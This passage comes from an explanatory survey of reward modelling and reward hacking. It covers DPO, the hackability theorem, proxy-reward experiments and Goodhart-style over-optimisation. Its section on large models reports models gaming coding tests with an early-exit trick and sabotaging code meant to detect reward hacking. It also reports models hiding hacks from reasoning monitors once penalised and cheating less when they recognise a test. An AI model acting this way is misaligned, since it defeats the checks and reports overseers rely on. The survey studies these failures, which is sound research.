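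Rafailov and colleagues prove, under mild assumptions, that this loses no generality, because any reward function can be converted to an equivalent one of the form $\beta\log(\pi/\pi_0)$ by subtracting a constant for each prompt. DPO selects the constants that make $Z(x)$ equal to 1. In the earlier example, the starting model gave a good answer 10% of the time and a bad one 90% of the time, with rewards of 1 and 0. With $\beta = 1$, $Z$ is 1.17 and its logarithm is 0.16, so DPO represents the rewards as 0.84 and −0.16. The difference between the rewards is still 1, which corresponds to a 73% preference for the good answer, and the best policy still gives that answer 23% of the time.

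With unlimited data and perfect training, DPO and classical RLHF therefore lead to the same policy. Rafailov and colleagues left open how the two methods would compare on unfamiliar inputs. In an early experiment, they trained models to summarise Reddit posts and then tested them on news articles. With GPT-4 as judge, DPO's summaries beat the reference summaries 36% of the time, compared with 26% for PPO's.

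### Two equivalent reward models that learn differently

A language model used in this way is an implicit reward model. An explicit reward model adds a small output layer that computes a score from the network's internal representation of the whole answer. In *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025) trained both types from the same language models, with the same comparisons and the same loss. With unlimited data, both types would have the same solution up to constants, so identifiability can't explain a difference in accuracy.

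The explanation starts with a simplified case in which every answer is one token and only the last layer changes. A language model's last layer has a separate row of weights for each token. Training on a comparison between two tokens changes only their rows, so the gap in reward between any two unseen tokens stays at its initial value of zero. The implicit reward model therefore does no better than chance on unseen answers, however well it fits the training data, just like a table with a separate entry for each answer. The explicit model scores all tokens with the same weights, so it can rank unseen ones correctly if the network represents similar meanings in similar ways.

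Razin and colleagues then trained all the layers on longer answers. They wrote four responses that agreed with a statement and four that disagreed, and trained reward models to prefer agreement. Both the explicit and implicit models ranked the original responses perfectly. On reworded responses, the explicit models were still perfect, but the implicit ones were right only about 2% of the time, far worse than guessing. According to their analysis of longer answers, this can happen because raising the reward of one response can lower the reward of another with a similar meaning if the two use different tokens.

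The difference was smaller with ordinary preference data, and it didn't always favour explicit models. These are the average accuracies for six language models with between 1 billion and 8 billion parameters:

| Training data | Test data | Explicit | Implicit |
|---|---|---|---|
| General chat | Similar comparisons | 75.2% | 64.6% |
| General chat | Reworded or translated answers | 66.5% | 60.2% |
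| General chat | Mathematics and code | 62.1% | 72.0% |
| Mathematics | Similar comparisons | 97.1% | 97.2% |
| Mathematics | Mathematics in a different style | 98.8% | 51.5% |
| Mathematics | Chat and code | 50.5% | 51.7% |

A rival explanation is that implicit models have a harder task, because they must learn to write good answers as well as recognise them. Razin and colleagues tested this with Hamiltonian cycles, which are routes through a network of points that visit each point once and return to the start. Such routes are easy to check but can be very hard to find. The implicit models recognised correct routes with 99.3% accuracy, slightly better than the explicit models' 98.0%, but produced no correct routes themselves. Razin and colleagues also proved that a model can learn to recognise correct answers without raising their total probability by more than a fixed factor, so an answer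 that was extremely unlikely at the start can stay extremely unlikely.

The DPO equivalence doesn't predict these differences, because it describes which rewards a language model can represent, not which one it will learn from limited data. The prediction that implicit reward models would handle rewording badly came from analysing individual training updates, and it was correct for the reason given. That analysis doesn't explain why models trained on chat did better on mathematics and code when their reward was implicit, and Razin and colleagues leave that question open.

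## The theorem that almost every imperfect reward can be exploited

A reward model that ranks most answers correctly still gets some wrong, and reinforcement learning pushes a language model towards whatever scores well. In *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, Skalse and colleagues ask when such a proxy is safe to optimise. They call a true reward and a proxy hackable if there are two policies, $\pi$ and $\pi'$, such that

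$$J_{\text{proxy}}(\pi') > J_{\text{proxy}}(\pi) \quad\text{and}\quad J_{\text{true}}(\pi') < J_{\text{true}}(\pi),$$

where $J$ is the expected return. Otherwise the rewards are unhackable. Ties don't count against a proxy, so a proxy that gives every policy the same return is unhackable, though useless.

Under Skalse and colleagues' formal definition, a proxy is hackable if there exist two policies that the proxy and the true reward rank in opposite order. In everyday use, reward hacking means that training on a proxy actually does damage, which the definition does not require. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, a survey by Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), nevertheless attributes the everyday sense to that definition.

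### A slightly wrong reward

Suppose a proxy for the cart's original reward gives 2 instead of 3 for staying at Right and is otherwise correct.

| Policy | Proxy return | True return |
|---|---|---|
| Move once, then stay at Right | 18 | 27 |
| Stay at Left for ever | 10 | 10 |
| Always leave Left, and leave Right a third of the time | 9.23 | 13.85 |

Switching from the restless policy in the last row to staying at Left raises the proxy return and lowers the true return, so the pair is hackable. Yet the two rewards have the same optimal policy, so a cart that maximised the proxy would also get the highest possible true return, 27.

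The theorem is that every pair of rewards is hackable unless one of them gives all policies the same return or both rank all policies identically. It holds for any set of policies that contains an open set, which roughly means some policy together with every small adjustment to its action probabilities. The set of all stochastic policies qualifies, and so does the set of policies whose return is within some fixed distance of the best, so the theorem still applies when low-return policies are excluded.

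The linearity of return gives a short argument for this. If a change of policy changes the occupancy measure by $d$, each return changes by the dot product of $d$ with the reward. Remove from each reward any part that no change of policy can affect, and rescale what remains to length 1. Call the results $u$ for the true reward and $v$ for the proxy, and choose $d$ in the direction $v-u$. Then

$$v\cdot(v-u) = 1-u\cdot v \quad\text{and}\quad u\cdot(v-u) = -(1-u\cdot v).$$

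Since $u\cdot v$ is the cosine of the angle between the two rewards, it is below 1 unless they point the same way, in which case they rank all policies identically. When it is below 1, a small step in the chosen direction raises the proxy return and lowers the true return. Such a step is always possible from a policy that gives every action some probability.

### Three policies, with and without a coin

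Without that room, the result changes. Take a one-step task with three actions:

| Action | True reward | Proxy reward |
|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | 3 |
| B | 2 | 1 |
| C | 1 | 1 |

If the agent must choose one action outright, it has only three policies. The proxy gives B and C the same reward but never reverses the true order, so the pair of rewards is unhackable. An agent that can randomise could instead choose A 40% of the time and C 60% of the time, for an expected reward of 1.8 under both rewards. Switching from B to this gamble raises the proxy return from 1 to 1.8 but lowers the true return from 2 to 1.8.

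Skalse and colleagues prove that for any finite set of policies, every reward has a second reward that is unhackable with respect to it and is neither trivial nor equivalent to it. To find it, they gradually rotate the original reward towards one that would reverse the ranking of some pair of policies. Two policies must tie before their ranking can reverse, so at the first tie no ranking has reversed. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) gives an exception to the original statement, in which all the policies' occupancy measures lie on one line. Suppose an agent chooses between two actions, and its three policies pick the first action with probability 0, one half or 1. The middle policy's return is always halfway between the other two, so two rewards that both distinguish the policies must rank them either identically or in exactly opposite orders.

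An engineer may not find an unhackable proxy even when one exists. Skalse and colleagues imagine a robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1 to its owner. A proxy that counts only the attic and bedroom is unhackable if the robot either cleans a room or doesn't. One that counts only the attic is hackable, because a clean attic scores higher than a clean bedroom and kitchen.

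### What follows for a neural network

The theorem doesn't strictly apply to language models, although their policies are stochastic because they give every token some probability. It requires every small adjustment to the table of action probabilities to be possible. A language model's table has more than $10^{4699}$ rows, and a network with billions of parameters can't adjust them all independently. The set of policies it can represent therefore contains no open subset of the full policy space. Skalse and colleagues say that their results for infinite sets of this kind are incomplete. They give one example that allows an unhackable proxy and one that doesn't.

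But the argument also works with the network's weights in place of the table. Each return has a gradient, the direction in which changing the weights raises it fastest. Wherever the gradients of the true and proxy returns point in different directions, some small change to the weights raises the proxy return and lowers the true one. An imperfect proxy's gradient is very unlikely to match the true gradient at every setting of the weights, so a change that exploits the proxy almost certainly exists.

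A proxy is hackable if its gradient points even slightly away from the true return's gradient, because some small policy change then raises the proxy return and lowers the true return. But policy-gradient training follows the proxy's gradient, and a small step in that direction lowers the true return only if the two gradients are more than 90 degrees apart. At 30 degrees, the step still improves the true return by 87% as much as an equally long step along the true gradient would.

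The theorem implies that there is something to exploit, but it doesn't establish whether or when training will find it, or how much harm would result. Skalse and colleagues write that hackability is "far from a guarantee of hacking". Their definition of hackability also covers behaviour that earns a low proxy return and a high true one, which is rarely a danger. Their example is that an agent learning to wash dishes is unlikely to solve climate change along the way.

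### Larger networks and sudden changes

*The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, by Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022), was an early systematic study of when training does find an exploit. They built nine flawed proxies for four simulated tasks: controlling traffic, setting pandemic restrictions, giving insulin to a diabetic patient and playing the Atari game Riverraid. They then trained networks on each proxy, varying the number of parameters by a factor of between 100 and 10,000.

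Larger networks tended to earn more proxy reward and less true reward. The true reward fell for five of the nine proxies, and for four of those five the fall came with a sudden change in behaviour as the networks grew. In one traffic task, the true reward depended on average commuting time, but the proxy used average speed. Small networks let their car merge onto the motorway, which slightly slowed the traffic there. Larger ones stopped the car on the slip road, which kept the motorway traffic moving. This raised the average speed because more cars were on the motorway than on the slip road, but the passengers in the stopped car were stuck.

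In Riverraid, one proxy rewarded a plane for surviving while shooting as little as possible, and the true reward was the game score. Although this proxy ranks some policies wrongly, larger networks flew better, survived longer and scored more points.

The theorem would class all nine proxies as hackable, so it did not predict which five would do harm or at what network size behaviour would change. The correlations Pan and colleagues measured between proxy and true rewards, over 30 runs of a policy, were more informative. The most highly correlated pairs showed no reward hacking and the negatively correlated pairs showed the most, but a positive correlation did not always prevent it.

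### Exploited rewards in the training of large models

Replacing a reward model with a check, as in reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), doesn't remove the problem. Wang, Tian and colleagues point out that a check on the final answer gives the same reward to sound reasoning and to a fabricated argument that reaches the same answer. In coding tasks, a model may also be able to change the tests.

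In November 2025, Anthropic researchers studied the consequences of exploiting rewards in *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*. MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues taught a pre-trained language model about ways to cheat on programming tasks, either through extra training documents or in the prompt. They then trained it with reinforcement learning on real Anthropic coding environments that they knew could be exploited. One trick was to make the program exit early with a code that the test software treated as success.

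The model learned to cheat, as they expected. It also misbehaved in evaluations unrelated to the rewards it had exploited: it cooperated with malicious users, reasoned about harmful goals and, when asked to work on code for detecting reward hacking, tried to sabotage that code 12% of the time. Ordinary safety training with chat-style prompts made the model appear well behaved in chats, but some of the misbehaviour persisted in agentic tasks. Telling the model during training that cheating was acceptable prevented most of the wider misbehaviour, although the model still cheated.

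The hackability theorem gives no reason to expect this spread, because it only compares returns within one decision problem. A tabular learner that found the early-exit trick would not have changed how it answered a malicious user. The spread depends on shared parameters and on what the model had already learned about cheating. The experiment doesn't show how often ordinary training produces such a model, because the researchers supplied both the knowledge of the tricks and the exploitable environments.

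Google reported a case from 2026 in which an attempt to discourage cheating was itself exploited. Dragan and Popa (2026), in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, describe a training run that accidentally applied a penalty for taking shortcuts to the model's written reasoning. The run was small and wasn't part of any production model. Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes the figures from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026):

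| Measure | Change during training |
|---|---|
| Features of solutions associated with reward hacking | Up 26% |
| Frequency of words about hacking in the reasoning | Down 61% |
| Share of hacks that the reasoning didn't mention | From 11.2% to 36.4% |

If the 26% rise reflects the number of hacks, silent hacks roughly quadrupled. In a comparable run where the penalty could no longer depend on the reasoning, the model mentioned hacking about as often at the end as at the start, which suggests the penalty caused the silence. Switching from open to silent hacking raised the penalised reward while making the model harder to supervise, which is the kind of change the definition describes. The theorem implies that an imperfect penalty will have such an exploit, but Google had to look at a training run to learn that a model would find this one.

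In a 2026 assessment of cybersecurity incidents, Anthropic reported that its pre-release audits had missed severe misalignment and that reward hacking during reinforcement learning gets harder to reduce as models advance. It has renewed its efforts to fix or remove training environments that reward bad behaviour.

Even so, some finished models cheat very little in tests. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports results from the safety company Gray Swan, which tested leading models on 25 scenarios in 11 environments. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra exploited the scoring in 0.8% of cases, and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash did so in 62.8%. Hackability can't explain this nearly 80-fold difference, because any imperfect rewards the two companies used would almost certainly be hackable.

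A low rate of cheating may also partly reflect a model's ability to recognise a test. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reports a tentative experiment with a task designed to tempt models into cheating. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 cheated in 34% of attempts, but in only 7% when the prompt began with a line saying that the environment was part of a benchmark measuring agent behaviour. With the same line, the earlier Fable 5.1's rate fell only from 57% to 53%.

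None of this work predicts which exploits a training run will reinforce. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) addresses that question with a formal framework for measuring which training pressures make a trait more common.

### Comparing a proxy with existing behaviour

If nearly every proxy is hackable, knowing that a particular one is hackable doesn't help an engineer choose between them. In *Correlated Proxies*, Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024) object that unhackability is too strict a standard to describe the proxies people consider reasonable. An engineer usually picks a proxy because it tracks the true reward for some familiar kind of behaviour. For example, among ordinary human drivers, higher average speeds go with shorter commutes.

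Laidlaw and colleagues therefore define proxies and hackability relative to a base policy, such as a model of human driving or a language model before RLHF. A reward counts as a proxy if its correlation $r$ with the true reward is positive over the states and actions that the base policy visits. The proxy is hackable if an optimal policy for it has a lower true return than the base policy. The cart's slightly wrong reward is not hackable by this definition. If the base policy chooses by coin toss at every step, the correlation is 0.98, and the proxy's optimal policy is also the best policy under the true reward.

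They also prove a bound on the harm. Let $G_{\text{proxy}}$ and $G_{\text{true}}$ be a policy's gains over the base policy in average reward per step, discounted and measured in standard deviations of each reward under the base policy. Then

$$G_{\text{true}} \ge \frac{1}{r}\left(G_{\text{proxy}} - \sqrt{(1-r^2)\,\chi^2}\right),$$

where $\chi^2$ measures how far the policy's occupancy measure has moved from the base policy's. The idea behind it is to split the proxy into a part that follows the true reward and a remainder that is uncorrelated with it. A policy can profit from the remainder only by visiting states and actions in different proportions from the base policy, and $\chi^2$ limits how much it can gain this way.

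Suppose the correlation is 0.8 and the proxy has gained one standard deviation. If $\chi^2$ is 2, the true reward must have gained at least 0.19 standard deviations. If $\chi^2$ is 4, the bound is −0.25, so the true reward may have fallen. The bound holds for any policy that visits only states and actions that the base policy sometimes visits. The policy doesn't have to be optimal, so the bound can apply to a partly trained network.

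The bound suggests penalising $\chi^2$ divergence between occupancy measures, whereas RLHF usually penalises KL divergence between action probabilities. These penalties can differ greatly when actions have delayed effects. In the insulin task, doses only slightly smaller than the base policy's can, over time, push a patient's glucose far outside the healthy range. The $\chi^2$ penalty also rises more when rare outputs become much more probable. If training raises a response's probability 1,000-fold to 1%, that response adds about 0.07 to the KL divergence but about 10 to $\chi^2$.

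Laidlaw and colleagues tested this on three of Pan and colleagues' tasks, on RLHF and on a small grid where a robot waters tomatoes. In RLHF, a larger reward model stood in for the true reward. These are the median true rewards over five runs, where higher is better:

| Training | Traffic (thousands) | Pandemic | Glucose (thousands) | RLHF | Tomato grid |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base policy | −2.28 | −12.26 | −72.6 | 16.37 | 5.86 |
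| Proxy alone | −57.38 | −29.57 | −599.0 | 9.16 | 2.35 |
| Proxy with KL penalty on actions | −1.33 | −12.20 | −73.4 | 16.81 | 6.33 |
| Proxy with χ² penalty on occupancy | −1.15 | −11.17 | −47.6 | 16.94 | 9.17 |
| True reward | −0.93 | −2.65 | −43.4 | Not tested | 8.54 |

In all five tasks, the proxy correlated with the true reward under the base policy, and optimising it without a penalty left the true reward below the base policy's. The occupancy penalty prevented this in every task and helped most in the insulin task, where the penalty on actions failed to improve on the base policy. Staying close to the base policy's occupancy protected the true reward, as predicted and for the stated reason. In RLHF, where a whole response counts as one action, distance between occupancies is the same as distance between actions, and the advantage of $\chi^2$ over KL was smaller than the variation between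 runs with KL.

The results in the table use the penalty strength that gave each method the best true reward. An engineer who has only the proxy couldn't choose the strength this way, although the theorem suggests a value based on the correlation. The five tasks were known or likely cases of reward hacking, so they show that the definition covers such cases, but not that it would exclude a harmless proxy like the one in Riverraid.

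Whether a reward counts as a hackable proxy under this definition also depends heavily on the base policy. One example is the plain bonus of 9 for each move to Right, which made shuttling the best policy for the cart. If the base policy is a coin toss at every step, this reward has a correlation of −0.23 with the true one, so it doesn't count as a proxy. If the base policy is to leave Left a tenth of the time and then stay at Right, the correlation is +0.13, and the reward is a hackable proxy.

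## The geometry of over-optimisation in finite problems

Even if nearly every proxy reward can be exploited by some policy, training may never reach such a policy. *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski, Bai and colleagues, 2023) studies how the true reward changes as training optimises the proxy. Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart, is the observation that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it a target. For a proxy reward, this suggests that optimisation first raises the true reward and later lowers it. Karwowski and colleagues explain this pattern by the shape of the set of occupancy measures, and derive a rule for when to stop optimising.

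### A path that bends at the edges

Occupancy measures form a polytope with deterministic policies at its corners, and return is linear on it. The cart's polytope is a triangle. Each occupancy measure has four numbers, but the frequencies of arriving in and leaving each state must balance, which leaves two dimensions. The corners correspond to staying at Left forever, moving once and then staying, and moving at every step.

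Karwowski and colleagues consider an optimiser that uses steepest ascent, always moving through the polytope in the direction that raises the proxy fastest. From a point inside, it travels in a straight line until it reaches a face. Going further would require a negative frequency for some action, so it moves along the face in whichever direction still raises the proxy fastest. The true return is also linear, so it changes at a constant rate along each straight stretch and can switch from rising to falling only where the path bends.

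In a stylised example, the possible policies form a triangle with corners at (0, 0), (2, 0) and (0, 1). The starting policy is at (0, 0.5), and the proxy reward is (1, 0), which counts only the first coordinate. Optimising the proxy moves the policy straight to the sloping edge at (1, 0.5), then along that edge to the corner at (2, 0).

| Point on the path | Proxy (1, 0) | True reward (1, 3) | True reward (1, 1) |
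|---|---|---|---|
| Start, (0, 0.5) | 0 | 1.5 | 0.5 |
| Edge, (1, 0.5) | 1 | 2.5 | 1.5 |
| Corner, (2, 0) | 2 | 2.0 | 2.0 |

The optimiser does the same thing whether the true reward is (1, 3) or (1, 1), but the true return rises and then falls in the first case and rises throughout in the second.

The difference comes from the angle between each true reward and the edge. Moving in a direction more than 90° from a reward lowers it. The true reward (1, 3) points 71.6° to one side of the proxy and the edge points 26.6° to the other, so they are 98.1° apart and moving along the edge lowers the true reward. For (1, 1), the angle between the reward and the edge is only 71.6°, so the same movement raises it. In this triangle, a true reward on the upper side of the proxy falls at the end if it is more than 63.4° from the proxy.

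Karwowski and colleagues also prove that, under steepest ascent, the proxy's gain per unit of distance never increases from one stretch of the path to the next. In the triangle, it drops from 1 to 0.894. As optimisation continues, the path turns further from the proxy's direction, so the true reward becomes more likely to fall.

### The angle between two rewards

Karwowski and colleagues measure how far a proxy is from the true reward by the angle between them, as in the proof of the hackability theorem. They first project both rewards onto the directions in which the polytope extends, which removes the parts of each reward that contribute equally under every policy.

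The projection removes exactly the potential-based shaping. The cart's original reward and the version shaped with a potential of 10 at Right are therefore 0° apart, even though their reward tables look quite different. The slightly wrong proxy, which gives 2 instead of 3 for staying at Right, is about 10° from the original. The plain bonus of 9 for each move to Right produces a reward about 110° from the original, so steepest ascent on it from inside the triangle lowers the true return from the first step.

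A small angle between the proxy and the true reward doesn't guarantee a small loss. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) constructs a problem with a very rewarding terminal goal and an instrumental goal that is useful only for reaching it. After reaching the terminal goal, the agent must spend a long time in an ordinary state, so its average reward is modest. If the proxy gives even a small reward for being at the instrumental goal, the best policy for the proxy is to stay there forever. Geometrically, the true reward is almost perpendicular to an edge of the set of possible behaviours, so a slight tilt is enough to make the other end of the edge score higher under the proxy.

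### A rule for stopping

Suppose an engineer doesn't know the true reward but is confident that it lies within an angle $\theta$ of the proxy. Karwowski and colleagues prove that some reward within that angle would fall between policy $\pi_i$ and the next policy $\pi_{i+1}$ if and only if

$$\frac{J_{\text{proxy}}(\pi_{i+1})-J_{\text{proxy}}(\pi_i)}{\|\eta_{i+1}-\eta_i\|} < \sin(\theta)\,\|MR_{\text{proxy}}\|,$$

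where $\eta_i$ is the occupancy measure of $\pi_i$ and $MR_{\text{proxy}}$ is the projected proxy. The left side is the proxy's gain per unit of distance. Dividing it by the length of the projected proxy gives the cosine of the angle between the proxy and the direction of travel. The condition is therefore another way of writing that this angle and $\theta$ add up to more than 90°.

The optimiser stops at the first policy for which the condition holds. In the triangle, the proxy has length 1 and gains 0.894 per unit of distance along the edge. With $\theta$ at 71.6°, the threshold is 0.949, which is above that gain, so the optimiser stops at (1, 0.5) and ends with a true reward of 2.5 instead of 2.0. With $\theta$ at 45°, the threshold is only 0.707, so the optimiser continues to the corner.

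The rule has to guard against every true reward within the angle, though most of them may be harmless. For example, (1, −3) is also 71.6° from the proxy, on the other side. Its value rises from −0.5 to 2 along the edge, and stopping early gives up all of that gain. An optimiser with access only to the proxy has no way to distinguish the two cases.

Karwowski and colleagues bound how much reward early stopping can lose, but the bound can be very loose. If (1, 3) is rescaled to length 1, the stopped policy is 0.16 below the best in the triangle, while the bound allows a shortfall of 1.92.

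### Thirty thousand small problems

Karwowski and colleagues then measured how often the true reward falls in practice. They used square grids of up to 14 by 14 cells, grids with a cliff the agent might slip off, trees of choices up to nine levels deep, and problems with random transition probabilities and up to 512 states. For each problem, they drew two random reward functions. They used one as the true reward and blended the two to make ten proxies, each further from the true reward than the last.

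Karwowski and colleagues computed each policy by value iteration, a standard method for solving finite MDPs, rather than training an agent by trial and error. Each policy either maximised return plus a bonus for randomness or chose actions by the Boltzmann rule. The researchers then gradually reduced the randomness, so "more optimisation" means a less random policy, not a longer training run. The computed policies approximate the path of steepest ascent, which takes too much computation to follow exactly except in tiny problems.

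The true reward rose and then fell in 19.3% of 30,400 data points. That percentage depends on the problems and rewards sampled, so it isn't an estimate for the proxies that engineers write. Larger angles between the proxy and the true reward went with larger drops, as the geometry implies, but the correlation was only 0.29. In the random problems used for that comparison, the fitted line predicts an average drop of at most about 3% of the range between the worst and best policies, even for a proxy at right angles to the true reward. The true reward tended to peak later when the proxy was closer to it. Drops were slightly smaller when agents discounted the future heavily, and the number of states made no clear difference.

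The stopping rule prevented every drop, but it was expensive. These are the losses of true reward compared with optimising the proxy fully, for the policies with a randomness bonus:

| Problem | Mean loss | Median loss | Largest gain from stopping |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cliff grids | 44.5% | 44.4% | 14.4% |
| Grids with a penalty-free path | 41.2% | 36.1% | 62.4% |
| Other grids | 28.8% | 21.1% | 20.6% |
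| Trees | 20.1% | 9.6% | 48.5% |
| Random transitions | 10.4% | 0.1% | 43.0% |

Average losses were similar with Boltzmann policies, from 10% to 44%. They were this high partly because about four-fifths of the cases had no drop to prevent. The rule did better when the angle was small, because it then stopped later. Karwowski and colleagues recommend it only where avoiding a drop matters more than performance.

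### What a trained network would have to show

The geometry suggests four things to look for in a neural network. Each could turn out to be wrong:

| Prediction | Evidence against it |
|---|---|
| The true reward rises, then may fall | It falls from the first update, although the angle is well below 90° |
| Drops are larger at larger angles | The size of the drop is unrelated to the angle |
| The true reward turns where the policy's path bends sharply | It turns while the occupancy measure is moving in a straight line |
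| The stopping rule prevents drops | The true reward falls before the rule says to stop, although the angle bound is correct |

The first is weak, because the theory also allows a true reward that never falls. The third follows from linearity and would be the most distinctive, but there are reasons to expect it to be blurred in a network.

One is that networks usually turn their outputs into probabilities with a softmax function, which never gives an action a probability of exactly zero. A softmax policy gets close to the faces of the polytope without touching them, so its path curves instead of turning a corner. The true reward can still rise and fall. Li, Woo and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Reward Hacking*, analyse a one-step problem with a main reward, such as correctness, and an auxiliary one, such as brevity:

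| Action | Starting probability | Chance of main reward | Chance of auxiliary reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing useful | 50% | 0% | 0% |
| Pursue the main reward | 45% | 91% | 10% |
| Pursue the auxiliary reward | 5% | 10% | 100% |

If the proxy adds the two rewards, the last action earns 1.10 on average and the second earns 1.01. The true reward weights the main reward at 0.9 and the auxiliary reward at 0.1, so the second action is much better. Under exact policy-gradient updates, the policy first moves probability away from the useless action, mostly to the second action, and the true reward rises. It then gradually shifts to the last action, and the true reward falls.

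The same pattern appears in the polytope, but with a sharper corner. The angle between the two rewards is about 52°. Steepest ascent on the proxy reward would raise the true reward from 0.38 to 0.62, where the probability of the useless action reaches zero. It would then follow the edge of the polytope, and the true reward would fall to 0.19. The stopping rule would halt the ascent at 0.62.

Training methods also differ in which direction they treat as steepest. *Fisher-Rao Gradient Flows of Linear Programs and State-Action Natural Policy Gradients* (Müller, Çaycı and Montúfar, 2024) studies a policy-gradient method that moves through the polytope itself. But its measure of distance gives more weight to changes in small frequencies, so it doesn't follow Karwowski and colleagues' straight lines either. Ordinary training differs more, because it moves the network's shared weights instead of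 the frequencies themselves.

The sudden changes in behaviour that Pan and colleagues found in larger networks are not clear evidence for the third prediction, because a larger network may be able to carry out a strategy that a smaller one can't. A test of the geometric explanation would have to follow a single training run and check whether the occupancy measure changed direction when the true reward began to fall.

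### Why the rule is hard to use at scale

The rule requires two things that an engineer training a large network doesn't have. The first is the distance between occupancy measures. In a small problem, Karwowski and colleagues can compute an occupancy measure by solving a system of linear equations with one unknown for each state-action pair. For large problems, they suggest estimating it from sampled behaviour, which they expect to be resource-intensive and noisy. Two long texts sampled from a language model will almost never be identical, so counting how often each one occurs won't give a usable estimate.

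Laidlaw and colleagues got around a similar problem by training a discriminator, a network that learns to tell one policy's states and actions from another's. Its outputs estimate how much more often one policy visits a state than the other, which is enough to compute the $\chi^2$ penalty. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) builds on this approach and optimises for the worst true reward that has a given correlation with the proxy. However, these methods compare policies by ratios of frequencies, and Karwowski and colleagues' rule requires the straight-line distance.

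The angle bound is the bigger difficulty. If the true reward lies outside the assumed angle, the policy can do as badly as it would without the rule. Karwowski and colleagues suggest estimating the angle from the amount of training data behind a reward model, or from expert judgements of the true reward.

This may also not be the right angle to measure. Commenting on the researchers' blog post, also called *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, John Wentworth objected that Goodhart's law is about generalisation, not approximation. If a proxy is within some small amount of the true value everywhere, optimising it loses at most twice that amount of true value. Problems arise when a proxy is accurate only in familiar circumstances. Wentworth's example was a British bounty on dead snakes, which worked until people began farming snakes to collect it.

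One of the researchers replied that such a proxy would have a large angle, because the angle gives equal weight to every state and action, including the snake farms. The bounty only looked close to the goal because people judged it by ordinary behaviour. This answers the objection to the theorem, but it means an engineer can't estimate $\theta$ by checking the proxy on ordinary behaviour. For a language model, the angle would mostly measure whether two rewards agree about gibberish, because nearly all possible sequences of tokens are gibberish.

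Another commenter, who had proved theorems about power-seeking, doubted that the results would transfer to language models at all, because training them with reinforcement learning is probably very different from ascending directly through the polytope.

### A test with a robot planner

There seems to be no published test of this stopping rule on a network trained by reinforcement learning. *Goodhart in the Planner* (Bakshi and Bose, 2026) comes closest, but it optimises against neural reward models by search instead of training. Its simulated robots start from a policy that copies demonstrations or recorded behaviour. At each step, a planner generates 256 random variations on the actions that policy would take next, a reward model trained on preference comparisons scores them, and the robot carries out the first action of their weighted average. The more the weights favour high scores, the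 stronger the search.

Bakshi and Bose derive their own rule for how hard to search. As the planner shifts weight towards high-scoring plans, the average score rises by less and less per unit of distance moved. The planner should stop when this rate falls to $\sigma$, the spread of the reward model's errors across the 256 plans. $\sigma$ equals the spread of the scores times the sine of the angle whose cosine is $\rho$, the correlation between the scores and the true returns of those plans. This is the same condition as Karwowski and colleagues', except that it measures distance and angle over the plans the robot is considering.

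That change makes the rule usable, because the distance can be calculated from 256 known weights and the angle can be estimated by asking someone to pick the better plan in each of 100 pairs. If the reward model's ordering matches that person's on 75% of the pairs, for example, the estimated correlation is 0.71 and the angle is 45°.

These are the average true returns on four tasks. "Drawer" and "plate" are robot-arm tasks with 500 computer-generated preference labels, and the other two are simulated running robots with labels from crowd workers:

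| Task | Copied policy, no search | Gentle search | Hard search | Calibrated rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | 412 | 480 | 262 | 357 |
| Hopper | 502 | 468 | 356 | 539 |
| Drawer | 898 | 707 | 504 | 840 |
| Plate | 1,111 | 950 | 436 | 959 |

The calibrated rule used the average of five reward models, while the other searches used one. This difference doesn't explain its advantage on the arm tasks, where hard search with the same five models scored only 611 and 351.

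As the search got harder, the true return rose and then fell on the two running robots, fell from the start on the drawer and plate tasks, and rose throughout on a fifth task, opening a window. Hard search made Hopper worse even with the true reward, so the reward model did not cause all of the damage. Accuracy on held-out comparisons was a poor warning sign. One drawer model ranked 88% of held-out pairs correctly, but its scores had a correlation of only 0.07 with the true returns of the planner's proposals.

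Given the true spread of errors, the rule did not choose a worse-than-average mix of plans at any of the 2,042 states that Bakshi and Bose checked. For individual decisions, the prediction that such a rule prevents losses held for the stated reason. The guarantee doesn't cover everything that can go wrong over a whole episode, for instance because the planner looks only 20 steps ahead. The calibrated rule still succeeded in all 50 runs on each of the drawer and plate tasks, but on both it earned less reward than the copied policy did without search. As in Karwowski and colleagues' experiments, the safer method gave up a good deal of reward.

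The 100 rankings in these runs came from the true return, which a real engineer wouldn't have. When one researcher ranked the pairs instead, and the reward model had been trained on the same researcher's labels, the robot opened the drawer in only 5 of 10 runs. The estimated angle was too small because the ranking couldn't reveal mistakes that the researcher and the reward model shared. Correcting for the many pairs that the researcher had called ties brought the number of successful runs back to 10 of 10.

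Karwowski and colleagues suggest that a stopping rule would be less wasteful as a signal to collect more information about the true reward. Optimisation then resumes with a better proxy, at a smaller angle to the true reward. They prove that this process ends at the best policy for the true reward if the estimates of that reward keep improving. Bakshi and Bose tried a simple version without the stopping signal, using half of the 500 drawer labels on the planner's own behaviour. Hard search then scored 834 instead of 504.

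## Over-optimisation measured in language models

Researchers have measured the rise and fall of the true reward in language models since 2022, a year before Karwowski and colleagues published their geometric explanation. Later work has suggested other causes, mostly to do with how a reward model's errors are distributed.

### A reward model in place of people

Measuring over-optimisation requires the true reward at every stage, and collecting that many human judgements is expensive. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human judges. They generated 100,000 pairs of responses, labelled the response in each pair with the higher gold score as preferred, and trained proxy reward models with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters on these labels. They then optimised a language model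 against each proxy and tracked the gold score of its responses.

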